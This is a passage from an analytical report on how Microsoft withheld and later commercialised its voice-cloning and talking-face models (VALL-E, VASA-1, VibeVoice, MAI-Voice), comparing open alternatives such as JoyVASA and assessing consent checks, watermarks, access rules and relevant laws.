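The copies helped with one problem that withholding had caused. *Cross-Domain Audio Deepfake Detection* (2024) describes a collection of real and fake speech for training detectors, with VALL-E among the five cloning systems. The researchers presumably used a rebuilt version, since Microsoft's was unavailable. This version tied for the closest match to the speakers' voices but had the highest word error rate, at 10.1%. After the team discarded clips with too many mistakes, the recordings based on TED talks included 452 VALL-E clips and 899 real ones. A detector trained on this collection would be prepared for a less accurate VALL-E than Microsoft's.

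Withholding delayed a weak public copy by about half a year and a good one by perhaps a year and a half. That seems a modest but real benefit, and Clark was right that it would not last.

### JoyVASA, an open relative of VASA-1

In November 2024, within seven months of VASA-1, a team mostly at JD Health, part of the Chinese retailer JD.com, posted the code for JoyVASA, a similar system that animates a photograph to match a voice recording. *JoyVASA* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) credits VASA-1 with several parts of the design. Like VASA-1, JoyVASA separates a face's appearance from its movement and uses a diffusion transformer to generate the movement from the audio.

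They used an existing model, LivePortrait, for the hardest part, which was separating a face's appearance from its movement, and trained only the part that turns sound into movement. They trained it on one Nvidia A800 graphics card with 5,578 video clips, compared with roughly 500,000 clips for VASA-1.

Cao and colleagues compared JoyVASA with four other systems on videos of 50 people:

| | Video distance (lower is better) | Lip-sync confidence (higher is better) | Image quality (higher is better) |
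|---|---|---|---|
| EchoMimic | 904.07 | 4.60 | 64.46 |
| AniPortrait | 623.00 | 1.98 | 74.85 |
| Hallo | 558.96 | 6.25 | 68.83 |
| JoyHallo | 755.61 | 6.36 | 69.15 |
| JoyVASA | 459.04 | 4.85 | 68.97 |

JoyVASA's videos were statistically the closest to real ones, but two of the other systems matched lip movements to the audio more accurately. On a second set of pictures, which included cartoons and artwork, JoyVASA had the lowest image quality of the five systems.

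The table doesn't include VASA-1. Its reported video distance is much lower, but it was measured on different clips, so the gap is weak evidence that JoyVASA was the worse system. The limits Cao and colleagues describe are better evidence. LivePortrait handles large head turns badly, and the team listed better real-time performance as future work, whereas VASA-1 was already fast enough for live video.

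JoyVASA is a simpler system with the same basic design as VASA-1. It probably drew as much on LivePortrait as on Microsoft's work, and the other four systems in the table show that talking-face research was advancing quickly without either.

Ovadya and Whittlestone also describe a composition problem, in which two harmless-looking pieces of research become dangerous together. By the end of 2024 someone could clone a voice with one free program and use another to animate a photograph to match. The result would have been good enough for some recorded messages, though a live video call was still much harder.

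### Voicebox and Voice Engine

Meta also held back a model of this kind, Voicebox, which it announced in 2023 and claimed could copy a voice from two seconds of audio. The Stack reports that Meta withheld both the model and the code until synthetic speech became easier to detect, and was working on hidden fingerprints that software could pick up without reducing audio quality.

Meta's condition was narrower and easier for outsiders to check than Microsoft's demand for certainty that VASA-1 would be used responsibly. One weakness was that a fingerprint identifies speech from Voicebox, but not from a copy whose developer leaves the fingerprint out.

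OpenAI limited its 2024 Voice Engine to a small group of clients, under the consent and disclosure rules described earlier. It also watermarked all the audio so that others could trace it, according to GZERO Media. Of the three companies, only OpenAI tried its safeguards on real customers at this stage. This favours restricted access, since a company that lets nobody use a model never finds out whether its consent rules work.

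### Fraud and safeguards

Consent checks for voice cloning existed before VALL-E. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe how, by 2019, the start-up Lyrebird was making its users read out particular phrases, so that a recording taken from the internet would not be enough to clone a voice. Such a check works only while the model stays on the company's servers, which is the main reason an open release of VALL-E would have been riskier than offering it as a service.

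None of the frauds in these sources traces back to Microsoft's research. The financial crimes of 2019 and the bank theft of January 2020 happened before VALL-E existed. In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received a robocall in a cloned voice, which GZERO Media cites as a sign of the damage already done to American politics. The call came a year after the VALL-E paper and six months after Plachtaa's release, but commercial cloning services were also available by then, so the timing doesn't show which tool the caller used.

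## What Microsoft released in 2025 and 2026: VibeVoice, and VASA-1 as a product

On 25 August 2025, about a year after saying it had no plans to widen access to VALL-E 2, Microsoft published the code and weights of VibeVoice, another model that could clone voices. Eleven days later it announced that it had removed the code. That November it began offering VASA-1 to business customers.

### VibeVoice and its withdrawal

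VibeVoice turns a script into a spoken conversation, such as a podcast, lasting up to 90 minutes, with up to four speakers. A user can supply a recording for each speaker, and the model copies the voice.

The *VibeVoice Technical Report* attributes the length largely to a more compact way of encoding sound. VALL-E produced 75 frames for each second of audio, with eight codes per frame, or 600 codes in total. VibeVoice produces only 7.5 frames a second and describes them with continuous numbers instead of codes from a fixed list. The researchers claim an 80-fold improvement in compression over EnCodec, the codec VALL-E used, which matches the drop from 600 to 7.5. Ninety minutes of speech takes 40,500 frames, which fits in the model's working memory of about 64,000 tokens. At VALL-E's rate, it would take 405,000 frames. A language model follows the text and the flow of the dialogue, and a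 diffusion network fills in the sound of each frame.

Microsoft said it had built two safeguards into the audio: a spoken notice that AI had generated it and an inaudible watermark. Such safeguards are weak in an open release because a user with the code can look for the step that adds them and delete it.

On 5 September Microsoft wrote that it had removed the text-to-speech code because it had "discovered instances where the tool was used in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". It did not describe the instances. On the project page, Microsoft warns of impersonation, fraud and disinformation, but it also calls VibeVoice a research tool and advises against commercial use without further testing. An ordinary advertisement would have gone against that intent as well as a scam call, so the withdrawal is poor evidence that anyone had used VibeVoice to impersonate people.

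Microsoft had also released the model under the MIT licence, which lets people copy, change and sell software with hardly any conditions, so the company could only ask users to follow the "stated intent".

The withdrawal came too late to have much effect. Volunteers made a backup on 4 September, after Microsoft had taken the repository down and a day before it restored the page without the code. Their version still clones voices from samples. It includes the original model and a larger one, and the volunteers have added training code for adapting VibeVoice to a new voice.

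The volunteers also wrote that Microsoft had removed its models, but at least one of them is available from Microsoft. In August 2026, the page for Microsoft's *VibeVoice-1.5B* had the same weight files, 5.41 gigabytes in all, that the company had uploaded a year earlier. Microsoft had withdrawn the code, which others had already copied, but left up the weights, which are expensive to make. Anyone could combine those weights with the volunteers' code.

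In December 2025 Microsoft released VibeVoice-Realtime, a smaller model that starts speaking after about 300 milliseconds. It can't clone voices and instead offers a set of presets, each stored as a file of precomputed numbers. According to the volunteers' notes, the download lacks some weights because Microsoft removed the ability to clone. Removing the weights is a stronger safeguard than a watermark, because restoring them would require training replacements, not just editing the code. Presets also make the model respond faster, so preventing impersonation may not have been the only reason for them.

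Researchers could run and study this version without getting a voice-cloning tool. Microsoft could have considered a similar release for VALL-E, whose ability to copy a speaker also depended on a voice sample. But that release would not have helped anyone build a detector for cloned voices.

### From Copilot Portraits to Photo Avatar

Microsoft started with deliberately stylised faces that could not be mistaken for anyone. In late September 2025, it announced 40 animated faces for voice conversations with its chatbot, Copilot, in *Introducing a more immersive chat experience with Copilot Portraits*. Users could not add their own faces. Microsoft opened the feature to a limited number of adults in Canada, the UK and the US, clearly indicated that they were talking to AI, and limited their time per session and per day.

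The ready-made faces rule out impersonating a real person, the main danger that the VASA-1 team had described. The time limits address a different worry, that people will spend too long talking to a chatbot with a face. Microsoft's announcement does not name the model that animates the portraits. The portraits do what VASA-1 does, but that alone doesn't establish that they use it.

There is no such doubt about Photo Avatar, which Microsoft opened to customers as a public preview on 20 November 2025, 19 months after refusing to release VASA-1. DONGLI (2025), in *Advancing Speech Innovation with Azure Speech in Microsoft Foundry*, wrote that VASA-1 powers it. Businesses can use its talking heads for customer-service agents or training videos, choosing from 30 standard faces or having Microsoft make a custom one from a single image.

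Microsoft's older video avatars need at least ten minutes of footage of an actor, and Microsoft's *How to create a custom text to speech avatar* puts the training at 20 to 40 hours of computing. A photo avatar, which uses VASA-1, needs only one picture, but it shows just a head, at the same 512 × 512 pixels as the research model. It runs at 25 frames a second, while the research model reached 40.

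The only customer DONGLI quotes on Photo Avatar is Gulf Air, Bahrain's national airline, which uses photo avatars to train pilots, cabin crew and engineers. Staff training is a kind of education, but it is very different from the fairer access to schooling and the therapeutic support that the researchers gave in 2024 as reasons for the work.

### How restricted access works

As of July 2025, Microsoft's rules let customers use ready-made avatars without registering but placed custom avatars under Limited Access. The ready-made avatars carry little risk of impersonation because customers cannot choose whom they look like.

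Microsoft had developed this kind of control for Custom Neural Voice, an older service in which Microsoft builds a synthetic voice from lines an actor records in a studio. For Bugs Bunny, the actor recorded about 2,000 lines. Microsoft's *Are you talking to me?* explains that customers had to apply, get the actor's consent and tell listeners that the voice was synthetic. The actor also recorded a statement acknowledging the project, and software checked that the voice in it matched the training recordings.

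Getting a custom photo avatar involves similar steps. The customer fills in a form describing the intended use, and Microsoft decides whether to approve it. Microsoft allows only the uses on its list, which include virtual assistants, marketing, teaching, entertainment and help for people with speech impairments. If the photograph shows a real person, Microsoft also requires a video of that person reading out a consent statement, but it requires no consent for an invented face.

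For video avatars, Microsoft checks that the person has read its consent statement on video and compares the face in that video with the training footage. The statement names the company that will use the avatar, which makes it harder for another company to reuse the person's consent. Microsoft's February 2026 instructions for photo avatars did not describe a face comparison, but its staff were setting up each avatar by hand and could compare the photograph with the consent video.

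A determined fraudster might be able to fake the consent video. He would already have the target's photograph, and could animate it with an open program such as JoyVASA and add a cloned voice. The face would match because it came from the same photograph. But he would also need Microsoft to approve his application, which is probably the stronger barrier. In May 2026 a customer who had applied and heard nothing asked about it on Microsoft's support forum (Amrutha M (2026), in *Custom Avatar*). One moderator told her that reviews usually took a week or two. Another said that only customers who work directly with a Microsoft account team were eligible, which would exclude most scammers.

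The same rule shuts out people with good reasons to use the service. Someone who has lost the ability to speak could benefit from an avatar with their own face, and Microsoft lists this kind of use as acceptable. But in January 2025 it was not offering custom avatars to individuals for personal use, so that person would need a company or charity to apply.

Microsoft also labels the output in two ways. It watermarks avatar videos automatically, but only approved users can ask for access to the detector, so a bank or newspaper that receives a suspicious video may have no way to check for the watermark. It also attaches a signed record of where the video came from, which anyone can read on a public website. According to Microsoft, this works only for mp4 files that the service generates in advance, not for live avatars. VASA-1's speed would be most useful to an impersonator in a live video call.

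### Whether customers still need approval

In June 2026 Microsoft began letting customers make custom photo avatars themselves, in hours instead of weeks. Microsoft's *Generally Available* (2026) describes the previous process, until then the only way to get one, as a bottleneck. It was slow and manual, depended on Microsoft's staff, and served a small number of partners. The notice does not mention approval or consent.

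"Self-serve" more likely means that approved customers can now do the work themselves than that anyone with an account can upload a photograph. When Microsoft introduced self-service for video avatars, it still required customers to register and wait for approval. A mid-June 2026 copy of its page on MAI voices refers people who want to clone a voice to a joint review for custom voices and custom avatars, so the avatar review still existed after the change. An unofficial mirror of Microsoft's avatar documentation from the same month also mentions a limited-access process for custom avatars.

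None of this states outright that a photo avatar needs approval, and a company that sells photorealistic copies of people ought to make that clear. The move to self-service matters even if customers still have to apply. When employees set up every avatar, they had a chance to notice that a supposed company spokesman was really a politician. Now an automatic check has to catch this, and Microsoft's announcement does not explain how that check works for a single photograph.

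### MAI-Voice: cloning from a few seconds of audio

Microsoft also began selling the ability that had made VALL-E famous, cloning a voice from a short sample. It announced a speech model called MAI-Voice-1 on 28 August 2025, three days after VibeVoice (SiliconANGLE, 2025), and gave developers access in April 2026. Moneypenny (2026), in *Introducing MAI-Transcribe-1, MAI-Voice-1, and MAI-Image-2 in Microsoft Foundry*, wrote that the model could clone a voice from a ten-second sample, subject to approval. Successors included MAI-Voice-2, introduced in June (Microsoft AI, *Introducing MAI-Voice-2*, 2026), and MAI Voice 2.1, available by the end of November (Microsoft AI, *MAI Voice 2.1*).

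| | Available to developers | Length of voice sample | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Voice-1 | April 2026 | 10 seconds | English |
| MAI-Voice-2 | June 2026 | 5–60 seconds | 15 |
| MAI Voice 2.1 | By November 2026 | 5 seconds | 23 |

Microsoft does not present these models as versions of VALL-E, and its statement that VALL-E 2 would stay a research project may still be literally true. But the models raise nearly the same concern about impersonation. In Microsoft's tests of MAI-Voice-2, which collected 2,222 responses in 11 languages, listeners preferred the synthetic speech 45.5% of the time and real recordings 44% of the time, with the rest tied. The tests didn't measure whether a clone would fool the speaker's family, but the quality is high enough for a convincing phone call.

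It is also cheap, at $22 per million characters, or about two cents for a minute of speech, so keeping scammers away depends on the access rules, not the price. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Voice-1 Model Card* (2026), the customer applies through Limited Access, then uploads the voice sample with a recorded consent statement from the speaker. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026) gives the same steps for the newer model. People who only want the ready-made voices don't have to apply.

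This is close to the approval protocol and detector that the VALL-E researchers asked for in 2023. Microsoft's 2025 rules for personal voice, the cloning feature that MAI-Voice uses, describe a watermark that identifies which synthetic voice produced a recording. Eligible customers can ask for the detector, but again the public cannot.

Microsoft AI overstates its safeguards, however, when it writes of MAI-Voice-2 that "No unlicensed voice cloning is possible." Someone could clone the speaker's voice with a free program, have the clone read the consent statement, and submit the recording. Microsoft's 2025 rules also made an exception for translated videos, which let an approved customer clone the voice of each speaker in a film without sending Microsoft a separate recording of consent. Trusting a film studio to have contracts with its actors is reasonable, but the protection then comes from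 those contracts rather than from Microsoft's system.

### The conditions of 2024

Neither DONGLI's announcement of Photo Avatar nor the June 2026 notice mentions the 2024 refusal or its two conditions, certainty of responsible use and compliance with proper regulations. In February 2026, three months after Microsoft began offering VASA-1, the team's project page still read "no product or API release plan", probably because nobody had updated it. By March, Microsoft's official page for the VASA-1 paper contained only the abstract and no statement about release.

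Microsoft could have argued that Limited Access met the first condition, since an application, a consent video and a list of permitted uses make abuse much less likely than an open release would. But Microsoft was already using Limited Access for synthetic voices in 2023, so the researchers could have proposed it for VASA-1 when they published the paper. Instead, they ruled out a product. Microsoft has not said whether it later found extra safeguards convincing enough to change its mind or settled for something less than certainty.

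Two new laws are relevant to the second condition. The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026 it has also required online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. It would apply to a sexual deepfake made with VASA-1, but not to a fake video call from someone's boss or a fake video of a politician giving a speech.

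The European Union's AI Act fits Photo Avatar much better. It requires companies that offer generators of synthetic audio and video to mark the output so that software can recognise it, and those who publish deepfakes to disclose them, with some exceptions. But the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks. Microsoft launched both the preview and the self-serve version before the August date, so customers started using VASA-1 before the marking rule was in force. Microsoft may still have added its watermarks and signed records with that rule in mind. Laws against fraud and defamation did apply to anyone who misused an avatar, but they had also applied in April 2024, when the researchers decided it was too early for a release.
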